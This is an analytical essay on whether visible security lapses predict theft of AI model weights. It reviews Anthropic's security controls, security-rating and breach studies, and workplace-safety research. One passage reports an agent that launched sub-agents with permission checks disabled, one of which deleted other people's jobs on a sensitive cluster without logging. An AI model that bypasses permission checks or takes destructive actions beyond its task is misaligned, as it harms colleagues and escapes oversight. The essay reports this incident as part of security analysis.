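Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) assumes that model weights and product systems share a good deal. It names six routes by which someone might steal the weights. Four are ways into the company: through employees' devices, suppliers, offices and cloud services. The other two are turning limited access into wider access and carrying the data out. None of the four ways in is specific to weights, and the cloud route includes internet-facing servers and misconfigured cloud resources, where many application-layer lapses occur.

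This counts against the strongest form of the separate-systems argument, that a poorly secured website could never affect the security of the weights. It is compatible with a weaker form, that an intruder might well get into the company through a product but would then face much stricter controls.

In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. This software release mistake would bear on the security of the weights if the same process prepared the software for the model servers. Ten months earlier, Anthropic had described stricter rules for code repositories that contain model weights and security infrastructure. Some changes needed extra reviews, programmers had to sign their changes cryptographically, and named teams owned the critical parts. If those rules were still in force, Anthropic used a stricter process for that code than for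 Claude Code, as someone who doubts that application-layer lapses predict weight security would expect, though outsiders cannot confirm it.

Suppliers are harder for a developer to keep track of. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on its human-feedback platforms, which about 50,000 people at outside companies used. A setting that Anthropic meant only for internal use had switched off both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. The failure concerned misuse of the models, not theft, but it shows that a company can overlook a large system when it reviews its own risks. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web, and said the discovery made it more likely that it had other, similar issues it did not know about.

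Product and research staff now also share AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks on a computer. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs belonging to other people. Anthropic was not logging this employee's use of AI and discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all use on sensitive clusters.

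Nothing in that account suggests that weights were at risk. It does show that staff who get used to skipping an agent's permission checks on ordinary work can use the same instructions on a sensitive machine, much as the argument from security culture predicts.

### What a developer can keep apart

A developer can share its office systems and still separate the weights from the rest of the company. It can put the weights on their own network, restrict access to special accounts, let only certain machines connect, require a second person to approve access, and limit how much data can leave. The table sorts the ten controls that Anthropic listed in February 2026 under these headings.

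| What the developer separates | Anthropic's controls |
|---|---|
| Networks | Isolation between more and less sensitive environments; refusal of sensitive operations requested from outside approved network locations |
| Accounts | Physical security keys for login; a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts |
| Hardware | Only approved company devices can log in to systems with weights; only approved software runs on employees' devices |
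| Approval rules | A second employee must approve requests for access to weights |
| Outgoing data | Limits on the speed at which data leaves; blocks on writing weights to storage outside the company's control; central monitoring for unusual activity |

Several of these controls are meant to limit the damage from a lapse. If an employee publishes a password by mistake, whoever finds it still lacks the physical key. The network-location rule is meant to stop attackers from using even a valid stolen credential on their own machines. The approval rule means that controlling one account is not enough to gain access. Under the version Anthropic described in 2025, an employee must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time of the request, and the permission expires automatically.

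The limit on outgoing data works differently, because it depends on the size of the weights. If a model's weights take up two terabytes, copying them takes 33 minutes at one gigabyte per second, more than two days at ten megabytes per second, and 23 days at one megabyte per second. Answers to users are text, which is much smaller than the weights, so even the model servers can work under a limit that gives the developer days instead of minutes to notice a theft.

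But the developer also has to move terabytes whenever it installs a model in a new data centre, and each such move needs an exception to the limit. In 2025 Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and expected that they would eventually make it very difficult to copy the weights before anyone noticed, even for an attacker who had compromised much else. In February 2026 it described them more modestly, as making large-scale copying slower and easier to detect.

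Customer demand makes some forms of separation harder. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), the RAND study that defined the five security levels, recommends that developers keep all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems and reduce the number of people with access. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues judged that most of their urgent recommendations were feasible within about a year and that leading developers had not yet fully adopted them. A developer can restrict who has access while its business grows, but limiting copies is harder when it sells the same model through three cloud companies as well as its own service. Developers can train models or store weights on a completely isolated network, but a server that answers the public needs some outside connection.

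Hardware can compensate for part of this. Confidential computing uses chip features to isolate a program and its data from other software on the same machine, including the cloud company's. Nevo and colleagues recommended it in 2024, though they thought it harder to put in place than their other urgent measures. Jain and colleagues put the added delay at roughly 10 to 20 per cent, and write that most model services run without it. In *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists what mattered most in AI security. Confidential computing, which still needed work, ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights ranked eighth.

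### What developers have published, and who has checked it

Anthropic's 2025 account accompanied Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The levels are Anthropic's own scale, separate from RAND's. Anthropic describes ASL-2 security as a defence against opportunistic theft, and ASL-3 security as suitable against sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. It said it had more than 100 controls in place and that 5.2 per cent of its employees worked in security or closely related roles.

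Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does not cover states that specifically target the company or what Anthropic calls sophisticated insiders, a term that includes any employee who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights. RAND's third level does include disloyal insiders. A developer could therefore meet Anthropic's standard in full and still be open to theft by an employee it trusts with the weights.

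The standard also applies model by model. In February 2026 Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not for the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. How well a company protects its weights may therefore depend on the model.

Anthropic's 2025 and 2026 accounts revealed more about which controls it has than about how completely they apply. In 2025 the company listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses" as continuing work, which implies that there were some. By August 2026 it was publishing the same ten controls with caveats, but it had blacked out the caveats on six of them, and rud.is notes that readers cannot tell which six. The secrecy is reasonable because a list of gaps would help a thief, but it also prevents the public from telling a control with a large exception from one with none. Anthropic also stated in August that neither it nor any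 other leading developer could yet stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable states.

Outsiders have checked some of this. Anthropic holds several general security certificates, including SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001, which required independent audits. They cover security practices broadly and were not designed to establish whether a criminal group could copy a model. Outside specialists also audited an early design of the ASL-3 controls and, according to Anthropic, suggested important improvements, which it does not describe. A design audit cannot establish that the company implemented the design, although Anthropic also pays outside testers to attack its systems.

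The published risk reports have had less outside scrutiny on this subject. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different part of the February report with access to some non-public material. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion there, which is a reason not to take the unreviewed parts on trust. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a formal role in overseeing the company, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports. The Next Web reported that it had not done so by mid-August.

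Auditing methods are immature. The specialists whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for Irregular, a firm that sells such audits. Their interest is a reason for caution about the ranking, but there is still no agreed method.

Anthropic's documents are not evidence that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI have the same controls, since these companies differ in their cloud arrangements and their policies on publishing weights. Aschenbrenner's reading of Google DeepMind's framework dates from 2024, so it cannot establish how the company protects its weights now. For each company, an observer would need to know which models the controls cover, which attackers they are meant to stop, what exceptions exist and whether anyone independent has checked the controls.

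### From a leaked key to the weights

The table uses invented numbers to show how much the separation matters. Suppose an employee publishes a key by mistake and a thief tries to use it. The thief gets the weights only if the key still works, it gives access to the company's internal network, the system that stores the models accepts it, and nobody notices the copying in time. Each chance in the table assumes that the conditions above it hold, so the overall risk is the four chances multiplied together.

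| Condition | Well-divided company | Poorly divided company |
|---|---|---|
| The key still works | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It gives entry to the internal network | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model storage accepts it | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Nobody notices the copying in time | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| All four | 0.2% | 17% |

The two companies made the same mistake and took equally long to cancel the key. The risk is still 84 times as high at the company whose systems are poorly separated, though news coverage of the two leaks might be identical.

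An observer who thinks a company is equally likely to have well or poorly divided systems should estimate the risk at 8.5 per cent, which is far from the true risk for either type. If poorly divided companies leak keys twice as often as well-divided ones, a leak raises the probability that the company is poorly divided from 50 to 67 per cent, and the estimated risk from 8.5 to 11 per cent. Learning how the company divides its systems would change the estimate much more, to either 0.2 or 17 per cent.

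Shared components raise the probabilities in the middle of the table. Suppose the well-divided company starts to use one staff login for both its internal network and its model storage, so that anything that gives access to the network also gives access to the storage. The chance of getting from the network to the storage rises from 0.1 to 1, and the overall risk rises tenfold, to 2 per cent, although every other control is as good as before. Someone who didn't know about the shared login would multiply the four original numbers and still get 0.2 per cent.

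A strong control late in an attack can make up for weak ones earlier. If the poorly divided company limits outgoing data so tightly that copying goes unnoticed only one time in 20, its risk falls from 17 to 1.2 per cent, even though its website, passwords and public record of lapses look no better than before.

Outsiders can sometimes find out whether a leaked key works, as Caturegli did with the xAI key that Elez published. Knowing that a key works doubles the estimated risk at both companies, to 0.4 and 34 per cent, so the ratio between them stays the same. What the key gives access to matters more. If it can only be used to send questions to a model, as with the xAI keys, the chance of entry to the internal network is close to zero at either company.

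Risk does not always grow in proportion to the number of leaked keys. Suppose a leaked key has a 0.2 chance of opening the internal network. If that is because one key in five opens it, each new leak gives a thief another chance. But the 0.2 may instead express an observer's doubt about whether the company's network is divided at all. In that case, if the first key failed because the network was properly divided, the next will probably fail too.

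## Statistical studies of visible security hygiene and later breaches

Ordinary data breaches, unlike thefts of model weights, are common enough to study statistically. Researchers have measured how careless thousands of companies' security looked from the internet and checked which of those companies had breaches or similar failures. These studies are the best available test of whether visible carelessness is associated with serious security failures. But most of the companies are hospitals, shops and other ordinary businesses, and the thieves were rarely after anything like model weights.

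Most of the studies use external security ratings, scores that a rating firm computes from what it can see of a company over the internet. Businesses use them to check suppliers, and insurers to decide whom to cover. According to Forrester's *Announcing The Cybersecurity Risk Ratings Platforms Landscape, Q4 2025* (2025), 78 per cent of enterprise risk professionals had adopted a rating platform.

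### How a rating firm scores a company

A rating firm does not need a company's permission to rate its security. *The Evolution of CyberSecurity Risk Ratings* (2020), a presentation by SecurityScorecard, which rates more than a million companies, divides rating into collecting data, attributing it to companies and measuring security.

Attribution, which means working out who owns each internet address, takes the most labour. *Risky Business* (Edwards, Jacobs and Forrest, 2019) describes how BitSight, another rating firm, did this in 2015. A researcher traced a company's subsidiaries through press reports and financial filings, looked up the blocks of addresses registered to them, and passed the result to a colleague to check. By then, BitSight had assigned 1.8 billion addresses to owners.

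About once a month the firm probed those addresses to see which services they offered. Some services, such as encrypted remote login, are safe to leave open, but others are risky, including old login programs that send passwords unencrypted and databases that outsiders can reach directly. The firm also found outdated encryption software and expired or badly signed certificates, the files that prove a website's identity.

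BitSight also had data on infected machines. Criminals often link these into a botnet, a group of computers under one controller. Many infected machines check for instructions at web addresses generated by a formula. A security company that works out the formula can register some of those addresses before the criminals do and record which machines connect.

The BitSight rating is a weighted average of four classes of evidence, according to IHS Markit's *Expanding our cybersecurity factors to global markets* (2019): infected machines, which carry the most weight, the company's diligence in updating and configuring its systems, its staff's file sharing, and any past breaches. The scale runs from 250 to 900, though BitSight uses only 300 to 820 in practice, and higher is better. Because past breaches lower the rating, a study of whether ratings predict a breach has to use ratings from before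 it happened.

These measurements overlap only partly with the lapses that make news at AI developers. A scan could find an open database like DeepSeek's, but the signs Edwards and colleagues studied do not include passwords published in shared code, source code released by accident, or a bug that shows one customer another's chat titles.

### Untidy networks and infected machines

Edwards and colleagues analysed 36,982 organisations that BitSight had observed during 2015. They measured failure by infections per employee, which has the advantage of not relying on organisations to admit to infections. They found no infections at 67 per cent of the organisations. They then calculated the rank correlation between infections and each sign of carelessness, where 0 means no relation and 1 means both put the organisations in the same order.

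The correlation with infections was 0.73 for use of the file-sharing program BitTorrent, 0.18 for faulty encryption settings, 0.17 for faulty certificates, and 0.14 for the share of risky services, which includes open databases.

File sharing can lead to infection because shared files often carry malicious software. An expired certificate doesn't infect anything, so it can correlate with infections only if the same organisations neglect both. Edwards and colleagues suggest that this happens, and call the common cause "security immaturity", which is close to the idea of poor security culture. If they are right, any one sign is only a weak indicator of that cause, since a correlation of 0.18 means that one ranking accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in the other.

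The paper reports that organisations which allow file sharing have 318 times as many infections per employee as those that don't, but its own equation gives that ratio only for an organisation sharing one file per employee. Among organisations with any file sharing, 90 per cent shared fewer than 0.02 files per employee, and at 0.02 the equation gives a ratio of about 12.

Contrary to expectation, organisations with infections had slightly fewer errors in their encryption settings than organisations without, which Edwards and colleagues could not fully explain. When they analysed each industry separately, file sharing was the only sign linked to infections in all of them. Faulty certificates and encryption settings were linked to infections in a handful, and in real estate a larger share of risky services seemed to go with fewer infections. A sign that is useful in telecommunications may therefore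 not be useful for AI developers, which the study did not treat as a separate group.

### Forecasting incidents from outside

Most companies survive infections without losing anything important. Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015), in *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, tried to forecast more serious incidents. They collected 258 measurements of each organisation's network. Some recorded poor configuration, such as mail servers that relayed anyone's messages, and others recorded spam, phishing and scanning coming from the network. The configuration data came from the first half of 2013, before the incidents, which occurred between August 2013 and December 2014.

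They used these measurements and more than 1,000 publicly reported incidents to train and test a forecasting program. At one setting it flagged 90 per cent of the organisations that had an incident and 10 per cent of those that had none, a likelihood ratio of 9. That ratio came from combining hundreds of measurements, and one would expect a far lower ratio from any single lapse.

But most of the incidents were attacks on websites. The largest of the three databases supplied roughly 700 incidents, including 368 attacks on web applications and 16 cases of cyber-espionage. The other two mostly recorded defaced web pages and floods of traffic meant to knock a site offline. Liu and colleagues left out physical theft and deliberate misuse by insiders because their measurements could not be expected to predict either.

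Liu and colleagues also had trouble deciding whose network was at fault. The defaced website of Mansfield, Ohio, was running on machines owned by Linode, a hosting company, so they assigned the incident to Linode's whole network. They explained that excluding such cases would have left too few to study. The same difficulty would arise with AI developers, which rent much of their computing capacity.

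### What a rating adds once size is known

Large organisations have more machines, staff and records worth stealing, and they also have more breaches. *Hospital Productivity After Data Breaches* compared 205 hospital-years in a breached group with 2,405 in a group that had never had a breach. On average, the breached hospitals had almost three times the assets and spent almost four times as much on health IT staff. The likelier explanation is that large teaching hospitals are bigger targets and have more places where something can go wrong, not that the spending caused breaches.

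A study that ignores company size can mistake the effects of size for those of poor security, especially if it uses security ratings, because larger companies tend to have lower ratings. In developed Europe, IHS Markit found that companies worth more than $5 billion had an average BitSight rating of 605, compared with 667 for companies worth less than $1 billion. Larger companies also had lower ratings overall in other regions.

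Hu, Levi and colleagues (2022), in *Supply Chain Characteristics as Predictors of Cyber Risk*, measured how much security ratings improve breach predictions based on company size and sector. They used BitSight data on 38,345 companies in health care, oil and gas, and retail, and records of breaches from May 2017 to May 2020. They built three models and tested each on companies left out of its training data. The first used only the number of employees and the sector. The second added the company's own ratings. The third added information about its suppliers and their suppliers, such as how many there were and how often they had been breached.

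Each model's score was the area under the curve, which is the chance that the model ranks a company that had a breach as riskier than one that did not. Guessing scores 50 per cent.

| Information in the model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Employees and sector | 76.5% | 26.5 points over guessing |
| Plus the company's own ratings | 77.8% | 1.3 points |
| Plus suppliers | 78.8% | 1.0 point |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain from ratings, but the gain is small. In 1,000 such pairs, the ratings would correct about 13 mistakes. They brought no noticeable improvement among the companies that the models ranked as most at risk, which are the ones a user would care about most.

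Size and sector account for most of the model's predictive power because the sample mixes giant hospital groups with small shops. AI developers are all in one sector, so size and sector would help much less in ranking them. Ratings might do relatively better in a uniform group, but Hu and colleagues do not report how well the ratings separate companies of similar size in the same sector.

Choi and Johnson (2021), in *The relationship between cybersecurity ratings and the risk of hospital data breaches*, controlled for size by matching 257 American hospitals that had a breach between 2014 and 2019 with 331 that did not. The two groups were similar in beds, finances, ownership and teaching status, and the six years of data covered 3,528 hospital-years. The study used only ratings from before each breach, so that the ratings would not already reflect it.

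Each extra point of rating was associated with 0.6 per cent lower odds of a breach, which compounds to about 45 per cent lower odds over 100 points. The model controlled for everything about a hospital that stays the same over time, so in effect it compared the year a hospital was breached with its other years. The result is evidence that a hospital is more likely to be breached when its own rating is lower. It is less direct evidence about which of two hospitals is safer, which is the kind of comparison needed to rank AI developers.

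The paper's estimates of the absolute risk of a breach are shaky. Its abstract gives a yearly probability of 14 to 33 per cent for poorly rated hospitals, while its results section gives 38 to 49 per cent for ratings of 400 or lower. At a rating of 400 the margin of error runs from 2.5 to 74 per cent, and from 450 upwards it includes zero. Choi and Johnson also chose a sample in which breaches are far more common than in the real world. About 7 per cent of its hospital-years included a breach, compared with under 1 per cent a year among the roughly 4,800 hospitals they started from. The 38 per cent figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the chance that a particular badly rated hospital will be breached next year.

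American hospitals must report any loss of more than 500 patients' records, and Choi and Johnson note that many of these reports concern lost devices, stolen equipment or staff looking at files they should not have opened, rather than hacking. They suggest this may be why BitSight's overall rating predicted breaches better than its narrower score for infected machines.

Even this academic work had ties to the rating business. Jacobs was at BitSight when he worked on *Risky Business*, two of Liu's co-authors were at a private company called QuadMetrics, and BitSight gave Hu and colleagues data and some feedback. Johnson's paper discloses that he advised BitSight in its early days and still held options in it. BitSight did not pay for the hospital study, and Burton's article about it for BitSight is titled *Independent Study Finds Hospitals With Low Bitsight Ratings Have Greater Breach Risk*.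 These ties don't make the numbers wrong. But apart from the broader network measurements that Liu and colleagues assembled from public sources, nobody outside the business has tested ratings with data that a rating firm did not control.

### What the rating firms say about their own ratings

Rating firms and their business partners have also studied the link between ratings and breaches. BitSight compared the ratings of 27,458 companies with 2,671 breaches recorded by Advisen, an insurance consultancy. Fagan's *From the Server Room to the Board Room* reports that companies rated 400 or below were more than five times as likely to have a publicly disclosed breach as those rated 700 or above.

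That comparison uses the two ends of the scale. The hospitals in Choi and Johnson's study had an average rating of 630, and a hospital rated 400 would be about two standard deviations below that, among the worst few per cent. The increase in risk relative to an average company must be smaller than fivefold. Fagan, a BitSight vice-president writing for customers, mentions no adjustment for company size and does not say whether the ratings came from before the breaches.

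SecurityScorecard's white paper on its own scores covers 99,076 organisations and 2,228 breaches from 2017 to 2019. SecurityScorecard used the breach data to weight its ten factors, which raised the correlation between grades and breaches by 37 per cent. With the new weights, organisations graded F were about 7.7 times as likely to have a breach as the comparison group. The firm ran 100 trials with a balanced mix of company sizes, which is more than BitSight's article mentions. But it chose the weights to fit breaches from those years, so the ratio could well be lower for later breaches.

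In 2022 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared BitSight's data on 365,000 organisations with its own records of incidents and claims. BitSight's *Study Finds Significant Correlation Between Cybersecurity Ratings and Incidents* (2022) reports that the overall rating and 13 more specific measures were correlated with incidents, and singles out how quickly a company repairs known flaws. Claims records include incidents that news reports miss, because clients who want to be paid tell their insurer about things they would never announce. Marsh McLennan also chose its own method. However, the announcement gives no effect sizes, and in a sample of 365,000 even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so significance alone doesn't show whether the ratings are useful.

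IHS Markit also had a commercial interest, since it sold investors signals derived from BitSight's ratings, but it published enough detail to show where the link between ratings and breaches is weak. It compared each company's rating with its industry's median and counted breaches in the following month. In North America, where breaches are best documented, the worst-rated companies had the highest breach rates, but 379 of the 934 breaches counted there (41 per cent) were at companies rated above their industry's median. In developed Europe, the lowest-rated group had a monthly breach rate of 0.27 per cent, lower than the 0.34 per cent of the group just above it.

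The firms sometimes claim more for this research than it supports. Campanelli's BitSight article, *Research Paper Validates Security Ratings' Correlation to Likelihood of Breach*, presents *Risky Business* as proof that ratings predict breaches. The main outcome in *Risky Business* was infected machines. Edwards and colleagues also looked at a small set of breaches and found that breached organisations were more likely to have infections and file sharing, but they called this finding preliminary.

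### Disagreement between ratings

If a rating measured a company's security well, two rating firms should score the same company similarly. Few published studies compare rating firms directly, so the evidence comes from neighbouring fields. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) compared four systems that score software flaws by how dangerous they are. It found that, after the scores were sorted into bands, the systems agreed about as often as they would by chance. Scoring a flaw is different from scoring a company, and the systems may be designed to measure different things. The same could be true of rating firms.

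Similarly, *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* (2016) ranked hosting companies by how much abuse took place on their machines and by how long the abuse stayed up, and found a correlation of only 0.38 between the two. Some hosts attracted a great deal of abuse but removed it quickly, so whether they counted as careless depended on the measure. The same is true of an AI developer that has many lapses but repairs each one within hours.

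Telephone and internet companies carry their customers' traffic, so infected customers make the companies look infected to rating firms. *Quantitative Cybersecurity Ratings* (2024), by the industry's trade association USTelecom, reports that BitSight and SecurityScorecard both removed their industry scores for telecommunications firms from their public websites after talks with the association. USTelecom has an interest in getting low scores taken down, but its complaint about customer traffic is fair. IHS Markit likewise found that technology and telecommunications were the worst-rated sectors in most regions and attributed this partly to customers' activity. AI developers that let customers run programs on their systems may have the same problem.

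On a comparison page for potential customers, BitSight lists "No substantial finding" for any link between its competitor SecurityScorecard's data and real-world risk, despite SecurityScorecard's own backtest. An insurance analyst at S&P Global Ratings, quoted in Banham's *Rating the Cybersecurity Rating Firms*, thought the rating firms could assess relative vulnerability but doubted that they could yet make accurate predictions.

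### Size, disclosure and what counted as failure

The table shows what each study counted as a failure, how it handled company size, and how the failures became known.

| Study | Failure | Company size | How the failures became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and colleagues | Infected machines | Infections divided by employees | Observed from outside |
| Liu and colleagues | Mostly attacks on websites | Size of network among the measurements | Public reports |
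| Hu and colleagues | Data breaches | Employee count in every model | Public reports, unevenly made |
| Choi and Johnson | Loss of over 500 patients' records | Matched hospitals | Reports required by law |
| Fagan | Data breaches | No adjustment mentioned | Public disclosure |
| SecurityScorecard | Data breaches | Trials balanced by size | Public disclosure |
| BitSight on Marsh McLennan | Security incidents | Not stated | Insurer's incident and claims records |
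| IHS Markit | Data breaches | Compared within industry, not by size | Breaches recorded by BitSight |

Uneven disclosure of breaches can distort the results in either direction. Large and famous companies find it harder to hide a breach and also tend to receive lower ratings, which would exaggerate the link between ratings and breaches. Careless companies may fail to notice breaches, just as they may fail to notice weight theft, which would make the link look weaker. Hu and colleagues also warn that reporting may have become more consistent over time. Hospitals come closest to full reporting because the law requires it, but the law concerns patients' records, so the data would not include a stolen research file.

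### From thousands of companies to one

Breaches are rare in any given year, so even a test as accurate as Liu's, the best result above, would mostly flag companies that do not have one. In the worst of Hu's three years, 1.55 per cent of companies had a known breach. At that rate, about 155 of 10,000 companies would have a breach, and the test would flag 140 of them. It would also flag 985 of the 9,845 others. Only about one in eight of the 1,125 flagged companies would have a breach that year.

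Fagan's fivefold difference can also correspond to a small absolute risk. If 0.5 per cent of companies rated 700 or above have a breach in a year, then 2.5 per cent of those rated 400 or below do, and the other 97.5 per cent do not. The difference is useful to an insurer with 10,000 badly rated clients, which would expect 250 claims instead of 50. For someone judging a single AI developer, a low rating would raise the estimated risk only from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent.

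Tracking AI developers would not settle the question soon either. If ten careless developers and ten careful ones had these same risks, we would expect about three breaches in ten years, two or three of them at careless companies. Chance could easily produce the same record even if carelessness made no difference.

The low base rate of breaches matters most for forecasting thefts. It matters less for judging whether a company protects its weights badly, because bad protection is probably far more common than breaches. Most badly protected companies avoid a breach in any given year, either through luck or because they don't attract attackers. If the initial estimate that a company protects its weights badly were 50 per cent, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 would raise it to 90 per cent.

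But it would be wrong to use Liu's ratio for that purpose. Suppose half of all companies are badly protected, and a sign depends only on how well a company is protected. Because breaches are rare, nearly half of the companies without a breach are also badly protected, and they show the sign as often as badly protected companies that were breached. The sign must then be at least about half as common among companies without a breach as among those with one, so the ratio cannot be much more than 2. A ratio of 9 means either that badly protected companies are a small minority or that the measurements partly detect something else, such as an organisation's size or how many attackers are interested in it.

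### From breaches to stolen weights

None of these studies uses the deliberate theft of one guarded asset by a capable attacker as its outcome. The 16 espionage cases in Liu's largest database come nearest, but they are too few to support a conclusion on their own. Liu and colleagues also excluded insider misuse, which RAND's experts thought was one of the main ways someone might steal weights.

Attackers who want patient records or credit card numbers can take them from any of thousands of companies, so they will naturally choose those with visibly weak security. Visible lapses then attract attacks as well as helping them succeed. An attacker who wants a particular unreleased model has to target the developer that made it, however good its public-facing security. Visible lapses therefore predict weight theft only to the extent that companies careless in public are also careless about their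 weights. *Risky Business* provides the most direct evidence on that kind of connection, and for configuration errors it found correlations below 0.2.

Company size is also a less reliable sign of risk for AI developers. In Hu's sample, a large workforce was one of the strongest predictors of a breach, presumably because larger companies have more data and more employees to trick. But a developer with a few hundred staff can hold a model that a foreign government badly wants, and a rating method tuned on hospitals and shops could not identify it as a prime target.

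Rating firms also cannot see much of what matters. Edwards and colleagues note that when an organisation moves to the cloud, its visible network shrinks and the cloud provider's grows. A developer that keeps its weights on rented machines may therefore be rated largely on its public website and office network. The studies that report effect sizes use data from 2013 to 2020, when companies kept more of their systems on their own networks.

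It is most reasonable to apply these findings to weight theft by the weakest attackers in RAND's scheme. An opportunist who scans the internet for open databases and working passwords behaves much like the criminals in these studies, and a developer with a low rating is probably easier for such a person to break into. The intruder would still need to get from the first machine to the weights, and the ratings don't measure how hard that is. Edwards and colleagues thought that password policies, security training and internal access control would probably be good measures of an organisation's maturity, but they could not measure any of these from outside.

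## Whether small failures foretell large ones in industry and at Microsoft

The argument from security culture depends on an organisation's small and large failures having common causes. Breach statistics cannot settle whether they do, because they show that failures occur together but not why. Researchers in workplace safety have argued about the same assumption since the 1930s, and they have far more serious failures to study. Investigators have also assessed the culture inside BP and Microsoft after serious failures at each company.

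### The accident triangle

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, a pioneer of workplace safety, published an analysis of about 50,000 incidents. He concluded that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Drawn with the major injury at the top, these numbers form the accident triangle. Many safety managers took it to mean that reducing minor accidents would also reduce deaths.

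The ratio alone does not support that conclusion. If a refinery had 300 slips and falls for every explosion, better flooring might halve the slips without preventing any explosions. Reducing minor accidents prevents serious ones only if both have the same causes, an assumption safety researchers call the common cause hypothesis. In *Applying AcciMap to test the common cause hypothesis using aviation near misses*, Thoroman, Salmon and Goode (2020) give a broad version of it, in which similar networks of influences may contribute to both near misses and accidents. The culture argument is a claim of this type, since it attributes failures to budgets, deadlines and managers more than to any one person's slip.

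Fred Manuele, Heinrich's best-known critic, pointed out that Heinrich had changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explanation, according to Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*. Manuele also argued that deaths and severe injuries often come without warning from smaller incidents. Yorio and Moore, in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, add that Heinrich's original data are no longer available, so nobody can verify or refute his figures. Several later studies found a proportional ratio between minor and serious incidents, but a study of medication errors in health care found no fixed ratio.

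### Near misses on the railways

Railways are a good place to test for common causes, because a near miss and an accident can begin in the same way. A driver who passes a stop signal may hit another train or find the track empty. Wright and van der Schaaf (2005), in *Near Miss Versus Accident Causation in the UK Rail Industry*, compared the causes of accidents and near misses at one British railway company. Yorio and Moore cite the pair's 2004 test on British railways as evidence that minor and serious events have consistent causes. Wright, Dabekaussen and van der Schaaf (2007), in *Predicting the causes of SPAD incidents*, used Dutch records of trains that had passed stop signals, and again found the same pattern of causes in accidents and near misses.

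This support is limited. Wright and van der Schaaf worked on both the British and the Dutch tests, and Yorio and Moore cite another study, by Saloniemi and Oksanen, in which minor and serious accidents had different causes. The Dutch test also compared events of a single type, in which the driver, the signal and the rules were much the same whether or not anyone was hurt. Its result is a reason to take a missed signal seriously, but it is not evidence about whether a railway whose passengers often trip on the platform will have more collisions. An open marketing database at an AI developer may be more like a passenger tripping than a missed signal.

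### Deaths in American mines

Yorio and Moore tested whether minor incidents at a workplace predict deaths there, using records of 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012. Mines must report injuries and certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls. For each type of event, they estimated how much one additional event raised the odds of a death at the same mine the following year.

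| One more event of this type | Reports, 2000–2012 | Odds of a fatal year, multiplied by | After adjusting for hours worked and the other types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 1,613 | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury costing or restricting working days | 99,643 | 1.10 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Other reportable injury | 47,643 | 1.19 | 1.01 (may be chance) |
| Dangerous event with no injury | 22,140 | 1.08 | 1.02 |

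Before Yorio and Moore adjusted for mine size, every type of event predicted a fatal year. But mines with more staff have more accidents of all kinds, and doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a fatal year by about 70 per cent. After the adjustment, the two most common types of injury had almost no predictive value. Much of the apparent predictive power came from size, as it did with security ratings.

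Near misses were a better predictor of deaths. Mines that went on to have a fatal year had reported almost seven times as many near misses per hour worked as other mines, but only about twice as many injuries that led to lost working days. About three-quarters of the near misses were unplanned falls of a mine's roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. Yorio and Moore speculate that near misses and disabling injuries have more causes in common with deaths than everyday injuries do. The type of mine may also explain part of the gap. Nearly half the mines in the sample were sand and gravel operations, which rarely have a roof to fall, and the models did not adjust for mine type.

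Yorio and Moore found a clearer triangle when they sorted mines by working days lost. After adjustment for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days in a year had 2.7 times the odds of a death the next year as mines that lost none. However, they picked the cut-offs after trying several on the same data, which tends to exaggerate an effect.

Even the stronger warning signs do little to predict deaths at a single mine. By the study's counts, a mine had a fatal year about once in every 300 years of operation. One more disabling injury multiplies the odds of a fatal year by 1.37, which would raise the yearly risk from about 0.33 to 0.46 per cent.

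### Injury rates at BP's refineries

On 23 March 2005 an accident at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to commission an independent review of its safety culture. BP set up and paid for a panel under James Baker, a former secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), or Baker Panel, examined all five of BP's American refineries and left the causes of the accident to other investigators.

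The panel distinguished personal safety from process safety. Personal safety concerns slips, falls and vehicle accidents, which usually hurt one worker at a time. Process safety concerns leaks, corrosion, excess pressure and failed alarms, which can cause fires and explosions. BP had worked hard on personal safety and its injury rates had improved. Its managers mistook the lower rates for evidence that they had process hazards under control, and the panel concluded that this gave them a "false sense of confidence".

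BP had better evidence than injury rates. Auditors kept finding the same problems, equipment inspections were overdue, and its Grangemouth site in Scotland had process accidents in 2000. BP also tracked some direct measures of process safety, but apparently did not understand or accept what they implied. It combined the refineries' figures when reporting them to senior managers, so an average could hide a bad result at one site.

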